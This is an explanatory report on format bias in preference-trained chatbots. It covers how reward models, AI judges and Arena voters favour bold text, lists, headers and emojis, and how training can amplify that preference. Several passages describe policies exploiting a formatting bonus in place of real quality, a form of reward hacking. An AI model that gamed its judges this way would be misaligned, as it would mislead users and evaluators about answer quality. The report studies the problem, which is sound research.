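# Format bias in preference-trained language models: headers, bullet lists, bold text and emojis

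## How preference training can teach a model to format

Format bias is a judge's preference for headers, bullet lists, bold text, emojis or similar formatting that the content of an answer does not justify. The judge may be a person or a program that stands in for people while a company trains or tests a chatbot. Chatbots such as ChatGPT learn part of how they answer from these judgements, so a model can learn to use the formatting its judges prefer even when the content does not justify it.

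Suppose someone asks what the capital of Australia is and how long parliament has sat there. A plain answer would be: "Canberra is the capital of Australia, and parliament has sat there since 1927." The same answer can also take this form:

```
# 🏛️ Capital of Australia

- **City:** Canberra ✅
- **Parliament has sat there since:** 1927 📅
```

The hash sign, hyphens and double asterisks are Markdown, plain-text marks that a chat window displays as a header, bullet points and bold text. The formatted version and the sentence contain the same two facts.

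Real answers usually differ in content as well as format. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on preference training, shows two answers to a question about sleeping better. An early language model's answer is one sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a quiet, dark room. The modern answer has headings, a numbered list and bullets, but it also adds advice about morning light and when to see a clinician. A reader may prefer the modern answer for its advice rather than its formatting. Much of the research on format bias tries to separate these two reasons.

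### From preference pairs to a policy

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. A model with only this training continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the output names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

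Developers fix this with further training. In instruction tuning, the model imitates example answers, and Lambert says formatting is one of the things it learns at this stage. Preference tuning then moves the model toward answers that people rate higher, a change he describes as largely a matter of style. Newer recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Since the model learns some of its Markdown by imitation, before preference tuning, a chatbot's heavy use of bullet points does not by itself prove that the preference data caused it.

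The best-known kind of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure. The instruction-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. The two answers and the mark form a preference pair. Developers train a reward model on many such pairs. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an extra final layer that gives each answer a single score. Finally, the instruction-tuned model, now called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy toward the kind of answer that scored well.

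The preference labels can come from human raters or, at lower cost, from an AI judge, which is a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers. GPT-4, for instance, supplied the ratings for UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of 64,000 prompts with four answers each.

Developers also use both human and model judges to compare finished models. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses GPT-4 to compare each model's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers that GPT-4 wrote. The Arena, a public site also known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena, asks visitors to vote between two anonymous answers. If the judges who label the training data and those who compare the finished models both favor bold text, the policy learns to use it from the labels and then ranks higher for using it, and nothing in the process flags a problem.

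*The Last Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on Markdown and the prose of language models, offers one possible explanation for raters' preference for formatting. It argues that raters come disproportionately from technical and educated populations and tend to score clearly structured text higher, so RLHF selects for headers, lists and bold. This is plausible, but it is a claim about raters' behavior that only records of their choices can test, for example through regressions on Arena votes.

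### How a score becomes a probability

Most reward models learn through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher scorer about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training penalizes the reward model by −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) on every pair. The penalty is about 0.31 when the preferred answer scores 1 higher and about 1.31 when it scores 1 lower, so training pushes the scores toward the raters' order. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

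The formula does not distinguish a gap caused by a better answer from one caused by bold text, because the label records only which answer won. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a study of format bias in human and automatic judges, includes a pair of answers to a prompt asking for five countries that start with S. A numbered list beats the single line "Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Singapore, Senegal", but the winning answer also names some different countries and opens with "Sure". The paper uses this same winning answer to illustrate both a preference for lists and a preference for an affirmative tone. Training a reward model on the pair leaves the same ambiguity about which feature made the answer win.

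Over many pairs, the ambiguity partly averages out, leaving the features that correlate with winning. Suppose raters choosing between two equally good answers pick the formatted one 60% of the time. The reward model that best fits their labels will give formatting a bonus of about 0.4, the natural logarithm of 60/40. This bonus is small compared with the reward gap between a good answer and a bad one.

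### PPO, DPO and best-of-n

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, call proximal policy optimization (PPO) the mainstream way to train a policy on a reward model. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the better-scoring kinds more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This is online training, because the reward model keeps scoring new answers from the policy as it changes. Some developers now prefer group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a simpler successor that rates each answer against a group of others and so doesn't need PPO's extra network for estimating expected reward.

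Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the policy's own probabilities, relative to those of the starting model, can replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, so training can raise the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. The original version is offline, meaning it uses one fixed set of pairs. In later online versions, the policy writes new answers and a reward model labels them.

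Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the answer with the highest score.

### Why formatting is the easy way to a higher score

Zhang and colleagues observe that it is usually easier to manipulate the format of an answer than to improve its quality. A model can put a word in bold in any answer, on any subject, whether the answer is right or wrong. But to correct a wrong answer about tax law, it needs specific knowledge that will not help it answer a question about geometry.

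The way these algorithms learn widens the difference, because they can only reinforce what the policy already produces now and then. A policy's formatting varies by chance, so a batch of samples will often contain some answers with bold text and some without, and the bonus can reinforce the bold text from the start. On a hard problem, every sample may be wrong, which leaves no correct answer to reinforce. The bonus for formatting also pushes in the same direction on prompt after prompt, while what the model learns about content is spread over thousands of topics.

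Best-of-n sampling shows the effect most simply. If a policy formats 20% of its answers, and its answers to a given prompt are otherwise equally good, then any positive reward bonus for formatting, however small, makes a formatted answer win whenever the samples include one. With eight samples, this happens about 83% of the time, so users see formatting in about 83% of answers.

With PPO, the result depends on the strength of the drift penalty, written as β. Rafailov and colleagues give the ideal policy under this penalty, which is also DPO's target. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. For two answers that differ only in formatting, training therefore multiplies the odds of the formatted one by e^(bonus/β). If raters prefer the formatted answer 60% of the time, as before, and the model starts out formatting half its answers,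 it ends at 60% when β = 1, which matches the raters' own rate. At β = 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used in their DPO runs, the multiplier is about 58 and the model ends at 98%. A model that started at 10% would end near 87%.

A real training run may not go that far, and real answers differ in more than formatting. Still, the calculation explains how a mild preference among raters could produce a chatbot that formats nearly everything. Although raters choose the formatted answer only 60% of the time, training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest. Experiments with deliberately biased training data have since measured how much of this happens in practice. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists formatting with length, confidence and flattery among the attributes that reward models may favour, and warns that policies can optimize for these in place of quality.

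### What an unbiased judge would do

The definition of format bias refers to formatting that the content "does not justify", and researchers have used two different standards to decide when formatting is unjustified.

Zhang and colleagues take a formatted answer, remove one feature such as bold text, and ask a judge to choose between the two versions. The win rate is the share of comparisons won by the version with the feature, with ties counting as half, so a judge that declared every pair a tie would score exactly 50%. Zhang and colleagues hold that an unbiased judge should score close to 50% (the "50% standard"), because the two versions are otherwise identical. Li and colleagues later treated 50% as the ideal for bold text and lists too.

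In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) instead measure judges against people. They also compare two versions of an answer, and they define a judge's skew as the share of pairs in which the judge picks the version with more of some feature, such as list structure. They argue that a well-calibrated judge's skew should be close to the human skew on the same pairs. This report calls this the human-rate standard.

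The same judge can look heavily biased by one standard and nearly unbiased by another. For example, an AI judge might read 100 pairs, each with a prose version and a list version of one answer, and pick the list in 80 of them, while people pick the list in 75 of the same pairs. By the 50% standard, the judge is heavily biased, by 30 points, and the people are biased by 25. By the human-rate standard, the judge is only 5 points off and close to well calibrated. Readers therefore need to know which standard the researchers used before they can interpret a report that an AI judge "favours lists 80% of the time".

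A judge and human raters can also pick lists at similar rates but disagree on individual pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues separately report a miscalibration rate, the share of pairs on which the judge disagrees with the human majority. For the invented judge, this could be as low as 5%, if it picks the list everywhere that people do and in five more cases, or as high as 45%, if all 20 of its prose picks fall on pairs where people wanted the list. The human figure also depends on the method of counting. Bharadwaj and colleagues took the majority of three judgements per pair. If each rater independently picks the list two times in three, a majority of three will pick it about 74% of the time.

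The 50% standard is most convincing where formatting can't help the reader. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the task is to categorise a news headline. Both answers are "Arts & Culture", and the preferred one is in bold, which has no obvious benefit for the reader. But numbered steps make it easier to follow a recipe or change a tyre, and a reader comparing two phone contracts is better off with the prices and terms in a list than in a paragraph. A judge that picks the list for such questions is probably right, though the 50% standard would count this against it. An explanation of why a war began depends on words like "because" and "although", which bullets tend to cut out. Bharadwaj and colleagues account for this difference when they label training data, using a prompt that records whether the user's question asked for a list, explicitly or by implication.

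The human-rate standard has the opposite weakness, since it treats people's choices as correct. A voter who skims may choose an answer for its look. Zhang and colleagues accept that some format biases may be intrinsic to human preference, but argue that these can still cause problems in training if developers don't address them. The drift penalty calculation supports their argument. If a judge exactly matches a human rate of 75%, the implied bonus is about 1.1, and at β = 0.1 the ideal policy would format practically every answer.

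That calculation assumes that people have a 75% chance of picking the list on each prompt. They might instead want lists on three quarters of prompts and prose on the rest. A reward model that had learned which prompts are which would then leave a quarter of the answers in prose. People pick the list 75% of the time overall in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing preferences prompt by prompt.

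## What human votes show about headers, lists, bold text and emojis

The Arena had collected more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025, according to *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025). Researchers have looked for format bias in the public votes in two ways. Some compare how often a format appears in winning and losing answers, and others fit regressions that try to control for other differences between the answers. Voters tend to prefer formatted answers under both methods, but the preference looks much smaller in regressions that also control for length.

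### Counts of winning and losing answers

Zhang and colleagues counted formats in four collections of preference pairs. Arena visitors labelled one and GPT-4 labelled two. The fourth, RLHFlow-Preference, merges many public datasets labelled by different kinds of judges. The table gives the percentage of preferred and rejected answers that contain each format, with the preferred answers first.

| Dataset | Judge | Pairs | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Average words |
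|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Human voters | 49,865 | 7.61 / 4.54 | 38.84 / 31.67 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 192 / 160 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 169,927 | 42.76 / 16.78 | 61.73 / 49.96 | 1.99 / 1.40 | 325 / 239 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61,135 | 3.15 / 2.62 | 34.52 / 27.88 | 1.08 / 1.00 | 198 / 175 |
| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixed | 700,000 | 2.40 / 1.74 | 14.99 / 10.77 | 0.49 / 0.61 | 167 / 140 |

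In the Arena data, when only one of two answers used bold text, voters chose that answer at least 63% of the time. The share is 63% (7.61 out of every 12.15 such pairs) if no pair had bold text in both answers, and higher if any did. The same calculation gives at least 55% for lists.

The paper contradicts itself on emojis. Its abstract lists emojis and links among the formats that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models favour, but its body reports that GPT-4 favours them and people do not. Emojis appear in roughly 364 of the winning Arena answers and 309 of the losing ones. This relative gap is smaller than the one in AlpacaEval but larger than the one in UltraFeedback, both of which GPT-4 labelled. Emojis were too rare in these answers for the votes to show much about whether people like them.

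Zhang and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4's preference for bold text and lists is typically stronger than people's. AlpacaEval supports this for bold text, where the gap is very wide, but UltraFeedback does not, since its gap for bold is narrower than the Arena's. They suggest that UltraFeedback shows less bias because its labels came from GPT-4's separate ratings of helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. AlpacaEval's gap may also depend on which models it includes. It compares 258 models with a single set of reference answers, so if the strongest models also used the most bold text, winning answers would contain more bold even if it did not affect GPT-4's choices.

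The same problem affects the human votes. Winning answers on the Arena were 20% longer than losing ones, so the counts don't show whether voters liked the lists or the extra material in them.

### How style control works

In August 2024 the Arena's operators tried to separate these influences with a method they called style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes. (LMSYS was the research group behind the site.) The ordinary leaderboard already used the Bradley-Terry model, with one score for each chatbot (β_A and β_B for chatbots A and B) in place of one score for each answer. A logistic regression finds the scores that best fit all the votes. Style control adds four terms to the gap between the two scores:

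P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature: length in tokens (words or pieces of words), or the number of headers, bold passages or lists. The matching γ is the weight of that feature in the vote. The regression estimates the γs and the chatbot scores together from the same votes.

LMSYS calculates z for a feature by dividing the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, (a − b) / (a + b), and then normalizing the result so that the weights of different features are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens is 0.02 on this scale between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The formula is cruder for counts that are often zero because, as published, it gives one bold phrase against none the same value as thirty against none.

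The regression can separate a chatbot's strength from its style because the same chatbot formats some answers more than others and faces opponents with different styles. If long answers tend to win regardless of which chatbot wrote them, the regression gives length more weight and lowers the scores of chatbots that usually write long answers. The adjusted scores estimate how often one chatbot would beat another if their answers had the same length and amount of formatting. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), which applies the method to votes from its own smaller site, the Arena's leaderboard has used style control by default since May 2025.

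### Length outweighs Markdown in the 2024 votes

LMSYS published the weights from three versions of the regression. The percentage in brackets for each weight is the chance that an answer wins if it is one normalized unit ahead on that feature and the two answers are otherwise even.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 (56.2%) | 0.031 (50.8%) | 0.024 (50.6%) | 0.019 (50.5%) |
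| Markdown only | – | 0.111 (52.8%) | 0.044 (51.1%) | 0.056 (51.4%) |
| Length only | 0.267 (56.6%) | – | – | – |

When the regression controls for length, headers, lists and bold text have little effect on votes. An answer one unit ahead on all three would win about 52% of the time. LMSYS called length the dominant factor and the Markdown effects second-order. These figures describe the chatbots and voters of mid-2024, and formatting has a larger effect in later votes.

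The weight for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added to the regression, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. Suppose a user asks for birthday party ideas and votes for a chatbot that gives twelve bullets over one that gives four ideas in a paragraph. A regression that includes only Markdown has to attribute this win to the bullets. A regression that includes length can also use battles in which a long answer without bullets won, and it attributes most of the effect to length.

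The size of the drop shows how strongly lists and length are associated. In an ordinary linear regression, the list weight with length left out equals the list weight with length included, plus the length weight times the extra length that comes with each unit of lists. Logistic regression follows this rule only approximately, but here it gives 0.111 ≈ 0.031 + 0.249 × 0.32, so one more unit of lists came with about a third of a unit more length. Adding Markdown features lowers the length weight only from 0.267 to 0.249, so very little of the advantage of long answers was due to their formatting.

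Small weights can still matter in training. If a reward model learned exactly these preferences, an answer one unit ahead on all three Markdown features would get a bonus of 0.074. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy from the earlier drift-penalty calculation would roughly double that answer's odds.

The leaderboard also changed when LMSYS controlled for length and Markdown together. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that had ranked surprisingly high, fell from 6th to 11th, and Grok-2-mini, a small xAI model, fell from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th, while ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first. The moves were this large partly because the top of the table was crowded. Five of the listed models shared 6th place before the adjustment, so a modest change in score could move a model past many others.

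The separate controls affected the two small models differently. GPT-4o-mini fell to 8th under length control alone and to 11th under Markdown control alone, while Grok-2-mini fell to 15th under either. GPT-4o-mini's larger drop under Markdown control suggests that it gained more from formatting than from length. But that drop overstates the effect of formatting, because the Markdown-only regression attributes some of the effect of length to lists, as the falling list weight showed.

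### Emojis and a cheerful tone

By early 2025 many chatbots had become more effusive, and the Arena team added emojis and tone to the regression. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues counted the emojis in each answer and used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to sort the answers by tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive.

The emoji count had a weight of −0.0039, which makes practically no difference to the chance of winning. A very positive tone had a weight of +0.0285 and a neutral tone −0.0258. Length again had by far the largest weight, at 0.2381. When Chen and colleagues left out length and Markdown, the emoji weight stayed slightly negative, at −0.0048, and the weight for a very positive tone rose to +0.0419. Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings under the new controls, and Claude 3.7 rose.

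The emoji result means that more emojis did not help an answer whose tone already matched its opponent's. Emojis and enthusiasm usually appear together, so the regression had to split the effect between them, as the earlier one did with lists and length. An emoji that makes an answer sound friendlier might still win votes, but the regression would attribute those votes to tone. Chen and colleagues published no version of the regression with emojis but without tone, and no margins of error for the weights.

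The raw results for tone are more striking than the weights, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These win rates are not adjusted for length or for which chatbots were compared, so a strong chatbot that was also wordy and cheerful would produce the same pattern. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and vote for it when it does.

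### Models that leave out Markdown

Most of the evidence so far concerns chatbots that gained from heavy formatting, but Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes two that seem to have lost votes for lack of it. Scale AI sells human feedback and other data services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that its records of human preference are useful.

Showdown runs inside Scale AI's chat application. During a conversation, the application occasionally shows the user an answer from a second, anonymous model beside the current model's answer. Scale ranked 13 models from users' choices between the two answers and, like the Arena, adjusted for style. It controlled for differences in length, total number of Markdown elements and loading time, and found that preference rose with all three.

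OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini often returned answers without consistent Markdown. Scale displayed these answers unchanged, and both models ranked low. Controlling for Markdown alone moved o3 from 9th to 5th, while o4-mini gained points but stayed 12th. However, o3 ranked 10th with length control and 11th with loading-time control, and was back at 9th with all three controls together.

The o3 result is useful because it is an exception to the usual pattern of strong models formatting heavily. It also suggests that formatting depends on how a site runs a model. In Caoui's Arena data, o3 and o4-mini used tables in roughly 30–40% of their answers, far more often than Anthropic's models. That put them among the heaviest users of tables there, while their answers on the other site were among the plainest. The sites may have given them different instructions. Whatever the cause, o3's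 ranking on either site partly reflects the settings used there.

Showdown's users had a median age of 31, and 89% had a college education. They were a poor group for testing the idea in *The Last Fingerprint* that educated raters favour structured text, because there were few less-educated users for comparison and Scale did not report formatting preferences by education.

### What the larger 2025 dataset adds

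Answers on the Arena became much more heavily formatted between the first style regression and 2025. Caoui compared about 106,000 battles from June to August 2024 with about 136,000 from April to July 2025 (the Arena's public "140k" dataset). The average number of bold passages per answer rose from 6 to 18, bullet points from 5 to 14.5, and headers from 0.7 to 3.4. The share of answers with an emoji rose from 2% to 15%. Answers grew only 77% longer, so formatting also became denser.

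These newer votes show a clearer preference for some formats. The simplest version of Caoui's model gives each chatbot its own score and accounts for length, readability and tone. In that version, an answer with a table would beat an otherwise equal answer about 57% of the time, and one with an emoji would win about 53% of the time. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text would win about 52% of the time. Bullets had a smaller effect, and headers had no detectable effect.

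Liu (2026), in a blog analysis of the same 140k dataset, also found that bold text predicted wins, and only word count was a stronger predictor. Bullet points had a slightly negative weight. Liu used different features and did not give each chatbot its own score, so the two analyses are not directly comparable. Together, though, they suggest that bullets matter less to Arena voters than complaints about bulleted chatbots might imply.

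Votes on the French site Compar:IA show a similar ordering. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses 137,113 battles there and finds that one standard deviation more bold text goes with 19% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 54%. This estimate controls for the competing models and other formats, but not for length. When the analysis allowed for combinations of formats, one standard deviation more headers went with about 10% higher odds, lists with 7% and emojis with under 4%. The combinations added almost nothing, so bold text went with about the same increase in odds whether or not an answer had headers.

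The newer results on emojis are positive, whereas the April 2025 weight was almost exactly zero. One possible reason is that Caoui recorded whether an answer contained any emoji, while Chen and colleagues counted them. Another is that Caoui used three classes of tone where the Arena team used five, so very cheerful and mildly cheerful answers fell into the same class, and the emoji term could capture the difference between them. The average effect is small in all of these analyses.

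### Differences between prompts and between users

Caoui uses more elaborate models to try to recover opposite tastes that an average can hide. One part of the method represents each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, so that the value of a format can vary with what the user asked. Tables were most useful when people wanted information or practical guidance, and did little good, or some harm, in writing tasks. Bold text helped most with mathematics and information-seeking and made little difference elsewhere. This is roughly what we would expect if voters judge formatting partly by whether it suits the task.

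The other part lets tastes vary from user to user. For formatting, differences between users were larger than differences between prompts. In the version with both kinds of variation, the average value of an emoji was 0.09, with a standard deviation of about 1.18 across users. The model assumes these values follow a bell curve, so about 53% of users would prefer an answer with an emoji to the same answer without one. For bold text, the share would be about 56%.

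Those splits are uncertain. In the 2025 data, the Arena identified users only within a session, and the average session contained about 1.2 battles. A single vote provides little information about a person's taste, so the estimated spread depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Caoui also calls the paper a preliminary draft and warns that Arena visitors include many engineers, researchers and enthusiasts, who may notice small differences in quality or formatting more than most people do.

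Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, had more votes per person. They took an older Arena dataset, selected the 115 users with at least 25 battles, and ranked the chatbots separately for each user. These individual Bradley-Terry rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They conclude that aggregate rankings fail most users.

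Treating this as a measure of taste would be misleading, though. Twenty chatbots form 190 possible pairs, and a user with 25 votes has seen at most 25 of them. Even if every user had identical preferences, rankings built from so few votes would often disagree. Gârbacea and colleagues also ranked the chatbots from the same votes using Elo, a method from chess that adjusts scores a little after each game, and the average correlation was 0.43. They think the Bradley-Terry method is more sensitive to individual taste, but it may just be more sensitive to noise.

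If Caoui's estimates are even roughly right, taste in formatting depends on the user as well as the prompt. A reward model that reads only the prompt and the answer can learn which prompts call for a table, but not that one user likes emojis in a recipe and another finds them irritating, because both may send the same prompt. Trained on their pooled votes, it would favor the format that the small majority prefers for everyone.

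### Does formatting win the vote, or come with better answers?

Better models may also format more, which would seriously distort the raw counts. Even a voter who cared only about accuracy would favour the answer with more bold text whenever it came from the more accurate chatbot. Style control corrects much of this distortion by giving each chatbot its own score.

A score for a chatbot's average quality can't correct for differences among its own answers. A model may write a list when it has six good suggestions and a short paragraph when it has one. Voters may then choose the list for its suggestions rather than its format. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where the model works through the steps, which makes the answer both longer and more likely to be right. Caoui makes the same point about length, whose measured effect probably includes some preference for completeness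 and accuracy.

Scale's loading-time result shows how misleading such a weight can be. Taken literally, it means that users prefer slower answers. Scale suggests that users may read a delay as a sign of careful thought, but allows that an unmeasured factor may explain the pattern. For example, slower answers may come from models that did more work, and users may have preferred what that work produced. The weights for bold text and tables could also partly reflect unmeasured qualities of the answers.

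Liu tried to get around the problem by looking at battles between chatbots with overall win rates within five percentage points of each other. In the full data, a model given only style features ranked a random winning answer above a random losing one 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the close battles this fell to 58.5%, while ranking answers by the chatbots' overall win rates scored only 53%. Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models.

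That is too strong a reading of 58.5%. Liu chose these battles because the chatbots had similar win rates, so those win rates could predict little. Chatbots with similar averages can also give answers of different quality to the same prompt. One may be better at French history and the other at tax law, and the better answer may also be longer and more structured. In Liu's results, the weight of word count fell from 0.58 in battles between mismatched models to 0.14 in close ones, as would be expected if much of the apparent reward for length came from strong chatbots that also write a lot.

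Votes are also noisy. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of more than 12,000 votes on chatbots with web search, three experts judged 100 of the battles. Excluding ties, they agreed with the user 68% of the time. Some of the disagreement may reflect legitimate differences in taste, but some is probably due to haste or error, which no model of style or quality could predict.

Style control can also overcorrect. When a table helps the reader, it makes the chatbot's answer better, but the adjustment takes away some of the credit. LMSYS acknowledges that what counts as a confounder (an outside influence to remove) is partly a matter of interpretation. The adjusted leaderboard therefore ranks chatbots with style held equal, which is not the same as removing format bias.

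A randomized trial would directly test whether Markdown itself wins votes. The Arena could show the same answer with Markdown to half the voters and as plain prose to the other half, then compare how often each version beats the same opponent. LMSYS proposed randomized trials of length and Markdown in 2024. Chen and colleagues still described their analysis as observational in April 2025, and two months later *Search Arena* left controlled causal work to future research. The Arena's current site has a copy of the original LMSYS post, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, which still presents the trials as a plan. It is unclear whether the Arena has since run them. Human ratings of edited pairs, such as those Bharadwaj and colleagues collected, come closer to such a trial.

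## How reward models and AI judges score the same answer with and without formatting

In an edited-pair test, a judge compares two versions of one answer that should differ in only one feature, such as bold text. This avoids most of the differences in content that complicate the Arena votes. If the judge keeps choosing the version with bold text, the bold text is the likely reason.

A reward model scores the formatted and unformatted versions of an answer separately, and the version with the higher score wins. An AI judge reads both versions together and can rate them as tied.

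### Removing bold text, lists and emojis from real answers

Zhang and colleagues collected answers to Arena prompts from seven open models, such as Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For each format, they selected answers that already contained it and paired each with a copy that had the format removed, which gave them 200 pairs. They tested seven preference models, all from 2024 or earlier, on these pairs. The table gives the win rate of the formatted version in percent, so 50 means no preference.

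| Preference model | Kind | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | AI judge | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | AI judge with special training for the task | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 |
| Pairwise-model | Model that compares two answers directly | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 |
| ArmoRM | Reward model that combines scores for several qualities | 98 | 50.5 | 55 |
| FsfairX | Bradley-Terry reward model | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 |
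| OffsetBias | FsfairX after more training, aimed at other biases | 77.5 | 84 | 28 |
| Zephyr | Chat model trained with DPO, scored by its own probabilities | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 |

All of the seven models except Zephyr favour bold text, five of them with win rates of 89% or more. The models also tend to favour lists, but less uniformly, and ArmoRM is almost exactly neutral on them.

The direction of emoji bias varies by model. Skywork-Critic nearly always favours the version with emojis, while FsfairX picks the version without them 85% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute FsfairX's bias to its training data, RLHFlow-Preference, where emojis were rare but slightly more common in the rejected answers. If they are right, a small imbalance in rare cases was enough to produce a strong bias.

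Training data doesn't explain every preference. Zephyr disfavours bold text, even though bold was slightly more common in the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, which it was trained on. It favours exclamation marks, with a win rate of 72%. Zhang and colleagues call this consistent with its training data, but in their own counts exclamation marks appeared in 22.5% of UltraFeedback's preferred answers and 24% of rejected ones.

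OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to counter other biases, including a preference for length. Zhang and colleagues point out that this data did not explicitly cover formatting. After the training, the win rate for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5% and the one for emojis rose from 15% to 28%, so both moved closer to a neutral 50%. The win rate for lists moved further from neutral, rising from 68.5% to 84%. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points at most, so chance is unlikely to explain that 15.5-point rise.

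They also credit ArmoRM with less format bias because it scores several aspects of content separately. ArmoRM is less biased on lists and emojis, but its win rate is 27% for links and 28.5% for an affirmative opening such as "Sure". An unbiased model would have a win rate of 50%, so 27% shows as much bias as 73%.

Some of the published win rates differ between the main results and a separate breakdown of wins, ties and losses. For GPT-4 Turbo on lists, the main results give 75.75% and the breakdown works out to 71%. For Skywork-Critic on bold, the figures are 99.25% and 98.75%. These differences don't change the conclusions, but Zephyr's win rate for lists is 50% in the main results and 82% in the breakdown, so it's unclear whether Zephyr is neutral about lists or strongly favours them.

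### A high win rate can come from a small bonus

GPT-4 Turbo called 53% of the list pairs a tie. It picked the list in 44.5% and the plain version in 2.5%, so when it did choose, it chose the list about 95% of the time. Its figure of 71% or 75.75% therefore combines many ties with a strong preference for the list in the remaining pairs.

Reward models hardly ever tie, because two long decimal scores are rarely identical. If a reward model adds 0.01 to the score of every answer with bold text, the bold version scores higher in every edited pair, just as it would if the bonus were 3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a bonus of 0.01 gives the bold version a 50.25% chance of being preferred, while a bonus of 3 gives it a 95% chance. ArmoRM's 98% for bold therefore shows that it favors bold text consistently, but doesn't show how strongly.

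A formatting bonus can put a worse answer ahead of a better one only if the bonus is larger than the difference in quality as scored by the judge.

Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which formatting reversed GPT-4's preference between two answers. The first prompt asks how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Answers A and B both give 148.51 metres, and GPT-4 preferred B. After the researchers put parts of A in bold, GPT-4 preferred A. The second prompt asks for the last word anyone will utter at the end of the world. GPT-4 preferred an answer that drew on religion and literature to one made up of imagined scenarios, but switched to the second answer after the researchers added bold labels and numbers to the scenarios.

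The examples show that bold text can outweigh a modest advantage in GPT-4's judgement, but neither involves a wrong answer beating a right one. The shadow answers are both correct, and the question about the last word has no correct answer. B's lead, which A overturned, also came partly from presentation, since Zhang and colleagues list LaTeX-style equations (LaTeX is a notation for typesetting mathematics) among the reasons B was better.

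### People choose structured answers too

A strong preference for lists looks like a machine error only if people don't share it, so Bharadwaj and colleagues had people and models judge the same pairs of answers.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered 100 single-sentence questions from the Arena. It then rewrote each answer to be more structured, with an instruction to change nothing else. A second rewrite, made from the structured version, was meant to remove that structure. The judges compared the two rewrites and never saw the original answer.

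The double rewriting, a method called RATE, is meant to cancel out GPT-4o's other edits. When GPT-4o rewrites an answer as a list, it may also fix a spelling mistake or tidy an awkward sentence. If the list were compared with the original, these repairs would count in the list's favor. After the second rewrite, both versions being compared should contain them.

Three people judged each pair. They were fluent English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom who had passed a recruitment site's test for AI rating work. They could call a tie and had to explain each choice. Bharadwaj and colleagues repeated the procedure for length, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three of the researchers rated the vagueness pairs themselves because that task needed expert knowledge. The study tested four open reward models and three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

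The reward models picked the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, an extreme bias by the 50% standard. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the human majority picked it at the same rate. The reward models disagreed with that majority on about 15% of the pairs (12.6% in a later section of the paper), the lowest miscalibration of the five features. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on over 50%.

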